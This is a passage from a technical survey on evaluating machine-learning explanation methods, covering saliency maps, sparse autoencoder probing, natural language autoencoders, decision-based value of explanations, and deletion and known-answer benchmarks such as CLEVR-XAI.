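Grad-CAM helped most with the images of huskies and wolves, where the network had learned to use the background of snow or grass. After the last round, people who had studied Grad-CAM's maps predicted 84.1 per cent of the network's answers, compared with 62.9 per cent for those who had seen no maps. The pointing game would count a map that highlighted the snow as a miss, even though people needed that information to predict the network's answers.

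No method helped on the task with two fox species. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows people where to look but not what to look for. Knowing that the ears matter helps little if both species have similar ears and nobody explains which difference counts.

They also compared utility with a faithfulness metric based on deleting the highest-scoring pixels. The relationship was weak and possibly negative, and some of the least useful methods scored among the best on the metric. This finding is uncertain because each task included only six methods. Deletion also produces unnatural images, so the result could mean either that faithfulness does little to help people or that this metric measures it badly.

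The networks in both experiments are now old, and repetitions with current image models are hard to find. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) argues that existing metrics neglect which alternative a user has in mind and how fine a distinction they want explained, a problem similar to the one with the foxes. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) studied explanations that describe how an input would have to change to get a different prediction. Common automatic metrics correlated only weakly with people's ratings, the correlations varied between datasets, and combining several metrics did not reliably improve them. But the participants rated the explanations without using them to perform a task, so a metric that failed to predict the ratings might still predict which explanations help people make better decisions.

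## Scoring explanations of a network's internal activations

An explanation can also describe a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce its output. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector that changes from layer to layer. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, this vector has 2,304 coordinates. Researchers explain such vectors with a short list of learned features or a passage of text. Downstream tasks can score both kinds of explanation, and some recent studies use controls that the nearest-neighbour test lacks.

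### Sparse autoencoders and the probing test

A single coordinate of an activation is hard to interpret because it tends to respond to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has coordinates by giving each concept its own direction. Under this hypothesis, an activation is a sum of a few directions out of many thousands.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such directions from unlabelled activations. In the basic version that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe, it computes

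h = ReLU(W_E·x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D·h + b_D

Here x is the activation and x̂ its reconstruction. The vector h is longer than x but mostly zeros. Each entry of h is the strength of one learned feature, and the matching column of W_D is that feature's direction. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ_i h_i

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises the use of many features. Suppose x is (1.2, 1.6) and three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild x from the first two features with strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, or from the third alone with a strength of 2. Both reconstructions are exact, but the strengths add up to 2.8 with two features and 2 with one, so training favours the single feature.

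A language model usually names a feature by reading the texts that activate the feature most strongly and proposing a description, such as "mentions of living rooms". The training does not guarantee that the features match human concepts or the concepts the network uses.

Sparse probing tests whether a sparse autoencoder's features are useful for classification. For a yes-or-no task, such as whether a text names a basketball player, the researcher averages each feature's strength over the positive training examples and over the negative ones. The *k* features whose averages differ most become the inputs to a logistic regression, the second classifier. The autoencoder has no target class, so its features can't leak a predicted label as document vectors can. The test therefore needs no label-only control.

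Karvonen and colleagues evaluated more than 200 autoencoders with this test, which they ran on 35 tasks, and with seven other measures. All the autoencoders beat a baseline that used *k* coordinates of the raw activation, which was 65 per cent accurate for one layer of Gemma-2-2B. This baseline is weak because the superposition hypothesis implies that single coordinates are poor detectors. A classifier that uses all 2,304 coordinates is a fairer baseline because it can learn any direction.

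### Sparse features against raw activations

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the fairer comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 datasets and mainly the larger Gemma-2-9B. They compared probes on 16 or 128 sparse features with five methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression and nearest neighbours. They measured the AUC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one.

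They mainly asked whether sparse features would help someone who already had the five methods. For each dataset, they picked the method with the highest AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data, first without the sparse probes among the candidates and then with them. Adding a candidate can lower the test AUC. If a sparse probe has a validation AUC of 0.91 and the best raw probe has 0.90, they would pick the sparse probe, even if its test AUC is 0.88 and the raw probe's is 0.90.

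By the information argument, features computed from the activation can't add information about the label, so any advantage has to come from making the label easier to learn. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore also tried conditions in which learning is difficult:

| Condition | What they changed | Effect of sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | Slightly worse |
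| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Unbalanced classes | 5 to 95 per cent positive examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No meaningful improvement |
| Shifted test data | Test texts translated or altered, on eight datasets | Often worse |

The validation data would have been misleading in the last two conditions, so the researchers compared one sparse probe directly with logistic regression on the raw activations.

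How often sparse probes win depends heavily on the strength of the baseline. Bricken and colleagues had earlier reported a slight advantage for sparse features on a single dataset, using each feature's highest value over all the tokens of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets. Sparse probes that used only the last token had beaten the raw baseline 2.2 per cent of the time. Sparse probes that used the whole text beat the last-token baseline 19.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers added a raw probe that learns which tokens to draw on, their win rate fell to 8.7 per cent, so more than half of the apparent wins had come from comparing a probe that used the whole text with one that didn't.

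*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested autoencoders on 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models. The concepts came from the descriptions of the autoencoders' own features, which should have favoured the autoencoders. A language model wrote texts that expressed each concept, and the supervised methods learned from 144 labelled examples per concept. One of these methods, difference in means, subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones and scores a new activation by its dot product with the result. The evaluation included texts that used a related word in another sense. For a concept about rivers, that could be a text about a bank that lends money. Difference in means was among the best methods at detecting concepts, and the autoencoders were not competitive.

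They also measured steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to bring a concept into the model's answer. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on its use of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency, and the score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a 0 on any rating makes the score 0. Ordinary prompting scored highest, followed by finetuning, and the autoencoders again scored below difference in means.

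Autoencoders may do worse at steering partly because of how their features are chosen and named. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled features with a supervised procedure, and autoencoders then came close to LoRA, the finetuning method they used as a reference. The AxBench score therefore depends on the descriptions as well as the features. However, the supervised procedure gives up an autoencoder's main advantage, which is that it needs no labelled data.

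Google DeepMind's interpretability team also published negative results in 2025, and said in the report's title that it was "deprioritising SAE research". According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), the report's results on a safety-relevant probing task were similar to the findings on probing and steering. The report is not fully independent evidence, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both it and the study by Kantamneni and colleagues.

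### What a loss to the baseline leaves open

The probing results are fairly direct evidence about how useful autoencoders are. Someone with labelled examples and access to the activations will usually do at least as well without one.

These results are much weaker evidence about whether the features describe the model correctly. Suppose a model represents basketball by one direction and an autoencoder finds exactly this direction. A logistic regression with enough labelled examples will find it too, so the correct feature doesn't improve accuracy. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even the model's true representations might offer only a mild advantage over an ordinary probe.

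In one of their failures, a feature for "living room" detected the phrase in English with an AUC of 0.99, but only 0.64 after translation into French, where it did not respond to the phrase at all. The model may represent the phrase separately in each language, in which case the feature is right and the task tests for a concept that the model stores in pieces. But the model may instead have a shared representation that the autoencoder missed, and the AUC does not distinguish the two cases.

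The labels of the second task can also be wrong. In a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one feature responded to many sentences that were labelled grammatical but contained errors. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the majority disagreed with a quarter of the labels. On the disputed sentences, the single feature matched the vote more often than a logistic regression on the raw activations did. This is partly automatic, because there are only two classes, so matching the vote on those sentences means contradicting the labels that the regression had learned to reproduce. Over all the sentences, the two were about equally accurate. Scoring the feature against the original labels would still have penalized it for detecting real errors.

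### Random features, known features and interventions

A good score is not proof of correctness either. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with one part held at or near its random starting values. In one version the feature directions stayed fixed, in another the weights that determine when each feature is active, and in a third the directions could move only a limited distance. They came close to fully trained autoencoders on every measure:

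| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the activations' variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing related ones | 0.72 | 0.73 |

With 73,728 features to choose from, a probe can probably find one that separates two classes even if training never shaped that feature to match a concept. The version with limited movement is a less strict control than it sounds, because it lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that starts at right angles to a concept can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it.

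Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of the four recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

Chanin checked the tests on artificial data by comparing each test's ranking of 35 autoencoders with how well the autoencoders' directions matched the true ones. For sparse probing, the rank correlation was between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks involving features common enough for the autoencoders to learn, and between −0.41 and 0.23 on control tasks involving rarer features. Sparse probing is therefore sensitive to correctness, but its scores reach a ceiling. With 16 features, nearly every autoencoder detected single known features with over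 99 per cent accuracy, although the average cosine between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Another test in the same suite deletes features to remove an unwanted correlation from a classifier. Chanin ran it on a perfect set of features, made from the known directions, which scored below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. For real models, Chanin measured how much the scores vary with the random seed. Two single runs of one-feature probing had to differ by 0.035 to count as reliably different, so a gap of 0.03, like the one in the table above, needs several runs to confirm. Using 113 datasets instead of five lowered that threshold to 0.004.

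Intervening on the model is a more direct test of faithfulness. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) trained a linear probe on the sparse features of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The probe classified the sentiment of film-review sentences with 76 per cent accuracy, and they used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to its output. Then they raised the strength of 116 features one at a time and measured how far each increase shifted GPT-2's next-word prediction towards "wonderful" or "awful". The rank correlation between the SHAP scores and these shifts was 0.26 for size and −0.05 for direction.

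So the features were useful for predicting sentiment, but their importance to the probe was a poor guide to their effect on the language model. SHAP may still have described the probe accurately, since a probe can rely on features that GPT-2 does not use. The intervention is also an imperfect measure, because when the researchers added or removed a sentiment word themselves, the preference moved in the expected direction only 70 to 77 per cent of the time.

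### Explanations in words and three judges

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the natural language autoencoder in 2026. It uses text to describe an activation. One language model, the verbaliser, receives the activation and writes the description. A second network, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from the description alone. Both first learn from activations paired with summaries. Training then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to closer reconstructions.

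This reward depends on whether the description helps the reconstructor, and a false statement can help. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description contained several wrong names instead, including "Gellell" and "Ellzell". These may still help the reconstructor infer that the source text gives a person's name and roughly how it is spelled.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, a study from September, therefore scored usefulness and truth separately. They used one language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as three judges with different inputs:

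| Judge | Input | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Explanation and a question | Answer questions about the source text, pick its continuation from ten candidates, or predict whether the explained model will answer, refuse or ask for clarification |
| Source support | Explanation and source text | Split the explanation into claims and check each against the text |
| Writing | Explanation | List unclear, contradictory or repetitive passages |

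The utility judge never receives the source text, so it can't look up the answer. The questions cover twelve properties of the text, such as topic, sentiment and tense, with 112 texts for each property.

For four natural language autoencoders released by Anthropic, the utility judge answered 79 to 86 per cent of these questions correctly and picked the right continuation at least 96 per cent of the time. But the source text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93 per cent of the claims in the explanations. Lek and colleagues also trained their own versions and found that unsupported claims and writing defects became more common as reconstruction improved.

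They then changed the training signal. The standard reward depends on the reconstructor's single best guess, which ignores some kinds of information. Suppose that the activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). A description that narrows it down to the first two is informative, but their average is (0, 0), the same as the average of all four, so the best guess is no closer. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards descriptions that help to model the whole range of possible activations. The table gives percentages, except for the last column, which is the number of defects per explanation:

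| Explained model | Training | Questions answered correctly | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 79.7 | 83.7 | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3 | 71.9 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 84.2 | 77.8 | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8 | 60.8 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 77.5 | 81.3 | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4 | 72.8 | 0.75 |

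Flow-NLA hardly changed the share of correct answers, but it cut the share of unsupported claims by 8.5 to 17 percentage points. A researcher who measured only correct answers would have seen no reason to prefer it. The two training procedures differed in other details, so the new reward may not account for the whole reduction.

An unsupported claim can still describe the model faithfully, because the activation may contain an association or a guess that the text doesn't state. The source-support judge skipped claims about future text or hidden computation, but it could still mark such an association as unsupported. Its verdicts are also automatic, like those of the other two judges.

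### The hard-negative test

An explanation might do well on the twelve kinds of question just by conveying the general subject. To test for more specific information, Lek and colleagues matched 1,316 texts into pairs with similar wording, and wrote one question per pair that the two texts answer differently. In their illustration, the texts are "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and the question is who lent the book. The judge answers the question for one text twice, once with that text's explanation and once with the explanation of the other text, the hard negative. The score is

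log( p(correct answer | own explanation) / p(correct answer | other explanation) )

An explanation that mentions only the lending of a book leaves both probabilities at one half, so it scores 0. In the experiment, the average score was between 0.6 and 1.1 at the start of training and rose to between 1.2 and 2.4 within a few hundred updates. The explanations therefore contained details of the particular text, even though most of their claims lacked support.

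Lek and colleagues split the score into the gain from the right explanation and the penalty from the wrong one, each measured against a baseline where the judge gets no explanation and can only guess. Late in training, the gain was 0.31 to 0.49 and the penalty was 0.91 to 1.86, so most of the score came from wrong explanations misleading the judge. They caution that a larger score can mean more useful explanations, more misleading hard negatives, or both.

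The imbalance partly follows from the design. The two texts share a question and a pair of possible answers, so an explanation that points to the right answer for its own text points to the wrong one for the other. If every explanation gives its own text's answer a probability of 0.8, the gain is log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 and the penalty is log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92. The gain cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, while the penalty has no upper limit. One would therefore expect informative explanations to produce a large penalty. The choice of pairs is the more important control in this symmetrical design, because knowing the topic doesn't help identify the right answer.

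The study has no raw-input baseline, such as a probe on the activation itself or a judge that reads the source text, to show how much information the explanation loses. Lek and colleagues mention CHIVE, another test from 2026, which measures whether explanations improve predictions of a model's behaviour beyond what the original text provides.

### Adding these controls to the nearest-neighbour test

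The newsgroup experiment used unweighted word vectors as a form of raw-input baseline, but tested them only with a nearest-neighbour vote. A logistic regression trained on the same vectors, with the true topics of the same roughly 3,750 labelled posts, would be a stronger baseline. If it also reached about 80 per cent, LRP would have made the task easier for a simple classifier without providing anything a better classifier couldn't learn from the text.

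One could construct a matched wrong explanation by weighting each word in a post by the average relevance it received in other posts with the same predicted topic. The document vector would then keep the predicted label and the topic's typical words, but lose whatever was specific to the explanation of that post. If CNN2's index stayed near 0.8076, LRP's explanations of individual posts would add little to a list of typical words for each topic.

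Relevance scores contain no claims that a judge could compare with the text, so their truth has to be checked another way. Their accuracy depends on the network, so the check has to intervene on the network or its input, as Xie and Al-Moubayed did with sparse features. The result should be reported alongside the index as a separate number. If Lek and colleagues had averaged utility and source support into one score, the standard training could have appeared to change nothing while the explanations became more useful and less true.

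## Evaluating explanations when there is no second task

A downstream test needs a task with known answers and a way to turn explanations into features for that task. Researchers often lack one or both. When they do, they can look for the decision the explanation is meant to support, or test the explanation against the model directly.

### Three cases where the test doesn't apply

The simplest case is a lack of labels. Suppose a company runs a purchased classifier on its own documents, but nobody has recorded the documents' true topics, which a nearest-neighbour vote needs. The company could use the classifier's predictions as labels instead, but explanations would then score higher for revealing the predicted label.

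In other cases the model does not output a class. For example, a model that estimates house prices returns a number, and a language model returns text. There is then no predicted class to explain, and no group of items with the same class for a document vector to lie near.

Finally, people may want an explanation only to understand the network. A scientist who studies how a network handles grammar may want a correct account of the network and have no further use for it. Scoring that account on a second task would measure only the part that helped with the task.

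One can always invent a task, but the score then depends on the invention. Suppose a price model uses both gardens and sea views. One explanation method highlights the garden, and another highlights the view:

| House | Price | Garden | Sea view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | No | No |
| B | 200,000 | Yes | No |
| C | 300,000 | Yes | No |
| D | 400,000 | Yes | Yes |

A researcher might create classes by dividing the houses at a price of 150,000. The garden then separates the classes perfectly, while the sea view classifies at most three out of four houses correctly. If the line is at 350,000, the results are reversed. The model and the explanations don't change, so only the choice of line determines which method scores higher.

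### Naming the decision that the explanation serves

A less arbitrary choice is the decision someone will actually make with the explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) describes such a decision by the available actions, the unknown state of the world, and a utility function u(a, s) that gives the value of action *a* in state *s*. The method also requires data showing how often each state occurs with each piece of information.

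They then imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows these frequencies and always chooses the best action. With information *V*, this person achieves an average utility of

R_V = E_v[ max_a E[u(a, s) | V = v] ]

Nobody with the same information can do better on average. Let R_∅ be the ideal result without any information about the individual case, and R_X the result with the complete input *X*. Guo and colleagues define three quantities:

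| Quantity | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | R_X − R_∅ | The most that anyone could gain from information about individual cases |
| Human-complementary value | R_X − R_H | The part of that gain that people's current decisions, *H*, do not already capture |
| Behavioural value | B_with − B_without | The change in people's average utility when they see the explanation |

The theoretic value doesn't depend on the explanation method. An explanation is computed from the input and the model, so, like a document vector, it can't add information to them. The ideal decision-maker doesn't need the model either, because they already know how inputs relate to outcomes. Explanations can therefore help only people who don't make full use of the information they have, and R_X is the best performance those people could reach with that help.

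One can compare explanation methods by calculating R_Z, the ideal result with only the explanation *Z*. One can also calculate R_{H,Z} − R_H, which is how much *Z* adds to people's current decisions.

### A worked example

Guo and colleagues use a doctor's decision about a biopsy as an example. A biopsy has a utility of 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Doing no biopsy has a fixed utility, set here to 0.5. The following figures for 400 patients are invented:

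| Shadow on the scan | Patients | Patients with the disease | Best action | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, irregular edge | 100 | 90 | Biopsy | 0.9 |
| Large, smooth edge | 100 | 40 | No biopsy | 0.5 |
| Small, irregular edge | 100 | 40 | No biopsy | 0.5 |
| Small, smooth edge | 100 | 10 | No biopsy | 0.5 |

With complete information, the average utility is 0.6. Without any information, the best policy is to biopsy no one, which gives 0.5, while a biopsy for everyone would give only 180/400 = 0.45. The theoretic value is the difference between 0.6 and 0.5, or 0.1.

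Suppose that doctors currently order a biopsy for every large shadow. Their average utility is (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 0.575, which leaves 0.025 to gain. One explanation shows only whether the edge is irregular, and another shows only whether the shadow is large. Either one alone would allow an ideal decision-maker to reach 0.575, so a test that scored them in isolation would rank them equally. But the doctors already act on size, so the size explanation adds nothing to their decisions, while the edge explanation could raise their average utility to 0.6.

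The behavioural value depends on what the doctors do. If the explanation of the edge leads them to skip the biopsy for half of the large, smooth shadows, the average rises by half of the possible gain, to 0.5875. If they also start ordering biopsies for half of the small, irregular ones, the average falls back to 0.575, and the explanation has changed 100 decisions without any overall benefit.

### What the framework finds in existing studies

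Guo and colleagues applied these measures to two published experiments in which people classified texts with the help of a model. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. The table gives the change in accuracy from each kind of explanation:

| Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Words highlighted by LIME | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Two similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
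| Words highlighted at random | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

People's unaided judgements had captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value, so there was a lot of room for improvement. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by between −0.02 and 0.01. Most of these explanations contained almost no information that was missing from people's own judgements.

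The researchers argue that their calculation would have predicted the second result. This is plausible, but they made the calculation after the experiment, and two experiments are too few to establish how often such predictions succeed. Random highlighting produced a gain of 0.07, compared with 0.10 for LIME, and the confidence intervals overlap. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from seeing any highlighting, which limits what the behavioural value can show about an explanation's content.

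The same approach can turn some questions about understanding into decisions. In another demonstration, Guo and colleagues trained one network on data with toxic comments and another on data without them. The task was to decide which kind of data a network had learned from, given an input and the sparse autoencoder features that mattered most for that input. Three features provided nearly all the information relevant to the decision, but the language model that stood in for human judges made little use of it, gaining only 0.02 in accuracy from three features and 0.04 from five. People might have used the information better or worse.

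The framework doesn't solve the company's problem, because it needs cases with known outcomes. It is also harder to apply to images or long texts, where every input may be unique. A calculation on past cases can then match each input to its outcome and make the ideal decision-maker look perfect. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar inputs and check the result on separate data, so the estimate depends partly on the grouping. If the utilities are uncertain, they calculate the worst case over a range of utility functions.

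None of the three quantities measures faithfulness. For example, Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical system, which highlights punctuation whenever the classifier is wrong, could have a large behavioural value.

### A limit on what attribution scores can do

Naming the task can also show that attribution scores are unsuited to it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that for some specified tasks about a model's behaviour, attribution methods that are complete and linear can do no better than random guessing. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

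For example, suppose two models each have a single input, with f(x) = x, g(x) = 4x − 3x² and a baseline of 0. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 1, so any complete method gives the input a score of 1 in both. Now suppose the task is to predict whether a small increase in x would raise the output. At x = 1.1, the output of f rises to 1.1 and that of g falls to 0.77. Someone who had only the score and thought the two models equally likely could only guess, but they could find out directly by running the model at 1.1.

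The theorem means that a good result on one task, such as sorting newsgroup posts, does not guarantee a good result on another. It does not imply that these methods fail at every task.

### What needs fixing when the output is text

For generated text, a researcher has to settle more than the choice of task. A language model produces one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores therefore have no fixed meaning until one has specified five things, which together form an attribution contract. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", and we want to know which English word led to "noir":

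| Element of the contract | Choice in this example |
|---|---|
| Model score | Log-probability of "noir" |
| What stays fixed | "Le chien est" |
| Output to explain | "noir" |
| Generation process | One token after another |
| Features that can receive attribution | The words of the prompt |

Under this contract, most of the attribution should go to "black". If the French words could receive attribution too, much of it might go to "Le chien est", because they help predict what comes next. Both attributions can be right, since they are for different questions.

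Nguyen measured the effect on 120 questions answered by OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model. When all tokens could receive attribution, the model's earlier output received 29 per cent and the question 25 per cent. The question also influenced that output, so it would be a mistake to conclude from these figures that the question mattered less. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy.

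The distinction matters when, for example, a summary contains an invented fact. Attributing the fact to earlier words in the summary suggests a problem with how the model continues its own text. Attributing it to the source document, with those words held fixed, may point to a passage that the model misread.

The contract makes the question precise, but researchers must still choose which question to ask. Keeping "Le chien est" fixed also excludes any influence the prompt had through those words, so the scores describe only part of the prompt's effect. A researcher who scored such explanations on a second task would also have to report the contract, because a different contract could change the score even if the model and explanation method stayed the same.

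### Deleting words

The alternative to naming a decision is to test whether the explanation is right about the model, for example by deleting words. Arras and colleagues ran three versions of their deletion test on the convolutional networks, always using relevance scores from the complete posts:

| Posts at the start | Class explained | Words deleted first | Effect expected from a good explanation |
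|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | True topic | Most relevant | Accuracy falls quickly |
| Misclassified | True topic | Least relevant | Accuracy rises quickly |
| Misclassified | Wrongly predicted topic | Most relevant | Accuracy rises quickly |

The last two versions check whether the scores identify the words that caused the network's errors. LRP produced a larger change than sensitivity analysis or random deletion in all three versions. The researchers averaged ten runs for random deletion.

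Computing these accuracies requires true topic labels, but the method can be used without them. The company with unlabelled documents could record how much the predicted class's score falls. For house prices, one can record how much the estimate changes. For generated text, Nguyen recommends changing only the features that can receive attribution and then scoring the original output again. Suppose deleting "black" lowers the probability of "noir" from 0.8 to 0.05 and leaves the other French words' probabilities unchanged. The log-probability of the whole translation then falls by log(0.8/0.05) = 2.77. If the model wrote a new translation instead, there would be no fixed output whose probabilities could be compared.

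Deleting words in sequence also helps with redundant evidence. If either "orbit" or "rocket" is enough for the model to predict "space", deleting one of them doesn't change the prediction, so we have to delete both to see that they mattered.

As Poerner and colleagues point out, deletion leaves broken sentences. Accuracy may therefore fall because of the gaps, even if the deleted words didn't matter, which is the same objection that led to remove and retrain. Random deletion is only a partial control, because it leaves different gaps from those left by deleting the most relevant words. Retraining adapts the model to the gaps but means testing a different model.

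The ranking of methods can also change between experiments. Poerner and colleagues describe a deletion test on a recurrent network for sentiment in which LRP did worse than Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and occlusion. LRP was applied to the network's internal gates differently in that test than in their own work, which may explain the result. Occlusion may also have had an advantage because it scores a word by masking it and measuring the change in output, which is almost what the test does.

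### Hybrid documents

Another option is to build inputs in which the rough location of the evidence is known. Poerner and colleagues made hybrid documents by shuffling the sentences of the test documents and joining them in groups of ten. An explanation scored a hit if the word it marked as most relevant came from a document of the class that the network predicted. The researchers discarded hybrids with no sentence from that class, since no explanation could score a hit on them. This removed 14 to 20 per cent of the newsgroup hybrids and fewer than 0.1 per cent of the Yelp review hybrids.

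A second test is based on grammar. A network reads the beginning of a sentence and predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. In "the children with the telescope are home", the verb is plural because of "children", so an explanation of a correct prediction should give that word the highest score. This test uses ordinary sentences, with nothing deleted or rearranged.

The table gives the share of hits for networks of one type, the gated recurrent unit. LIMSSE is the researchers' own method, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs for short extracts from the text:

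| Explanation method | Review hybrids | Newsgroup hybrids | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| LIMSSE | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Occlusion of single words | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Random word | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

LIMSSE did best on the hybrid documents but poorly on grammar, where choosing the word before the verb would have scored 0.66. Its extracts were at most six words long, so it couldn't detect a connection between words further apart. A researcher who had used only hybrid documents would have missed this weakness. The results of tests with known answers therefore also depend on the choice of task, though the task here is the one the model already performs.

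The random row also matters because, with only two classes, a random word in a review hybrid often comes from the right class. A score of 0.69 on that task is therefore not evidence that an explanation method works. Gradient length scored even lower, perhaps because it has no sign.

Both tests assume that the model's evidence is where the researchers expect it to be. Poerner and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, such as a positive review that contains a complaint, or the word "few", which signals a plural verb without being its subject. The surname Kolstad could be another exception. If it appeared in a sentence from a medical post, a network might take it as evidence for electronics, and a faithful explanation that marked it would be counted as a miss. The researchers consider the scores unreliable as absolute values but still suitable for comparing methods. The comparison is fair only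 if such exceptions affect the methods about equally, and they could penalise the most faithful method most.

### Images with known answers

CLEVR-XAI applies the idea to images. Arras and colleagues introduced this benchmark of 10,000 computer-generated scenes in the later paper that criticised object localisation with photographs. Each scene contains 3 to 10 simple objects on a plain grey surface, and a network answers questions such as what material the small cyan sphere is made of. The program that creates the scene records which pixels belong to which object, so nobody has to mark them by hand. The background contains no useful information, and different questions about the same scene should produce different explanations.

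The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 complex ones that may involve several. The network answered 98.2 per cent of the simple questions correctly. The researchers scored explanations of the correct answers in two ways:

- **Mass accuracy** is the share of all relevance that lies on the target object.
- **Rank accuracy** takes as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the object has, and gives the share of them that lie on it.

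| Explanation method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 |

Neither measure requires the map to cover the whole object, provided that the relevance lies within it.

These are best-case results, because the researchers used the benchmark to choose each method's settings. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with an average colour as its baseline image, but only 0.27 with the usual black one. LRP scored 0.85 with one rule, but the rule closest to the one in the newsgroup experiment performed very poorly when used in every layer. The benchmark therefore supports particular versions of these methods, and a user who has no known answers to check against may not know which version to choose.

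The scores also depend on the network. LRP's mass accuracy rose from 0.85 to 0.90 on questions that the network answered with very high confidence. An uncertain network may base its answer on several objects, and a faithful explanation would then score lower.

The central assumption is that the network relies mainly on the target object. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about colour, whose answers are visible only on that object. LRP's mass accuracy was 0.87 on these questions, about the same as on all simple questions. The assumption is reasonable but not exact. To find the only small cyan sphere, a network may need to examine the other objects and rule them out, and it could recognise a shape partly from its shadow, which the object's mask leaves out. Some of the 15 per cent of relevance that falls outside the mask could therefore be faithful.

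### What these tests can replace

Deletion and known-answer tests can replace a second task when the question is whether an explanation describes the model correctly. For a scientist who wants a correct account of a network, these tests are more relevant than downstream accuracy. Using both kinds helps because they fail for different reasons. Deletion tests use real data but damage it. Known-answer tests leave the sentences or images intact, but these are often artificial, so a method that did well on CLEVR-XAI might still do badly on photographs.

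Scores on benchmarks such as CLEVR-XAI can't replace a measurement of usefulness. Grad-CAM came last among the ten methods on CLEVR-XAI by mass accuracy, yet in the experiment by Colin and colleagues it helped people most in predicting how a network would classify huskies and wolves. The networks and images were different, so the two results don't contradict each other. One possible reason for the difference is that Grad-CAM produces coarse maps, which lose accuracy on small objects but are good enough to show that a network is relying on the snow.

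The company with unlabelled documents could therefore use deletion to choose between explanation methods for its classifier. To find out whether the explanations help its staff, it would have to label a sample of documents and compare the staff's decisions with and without explanations.
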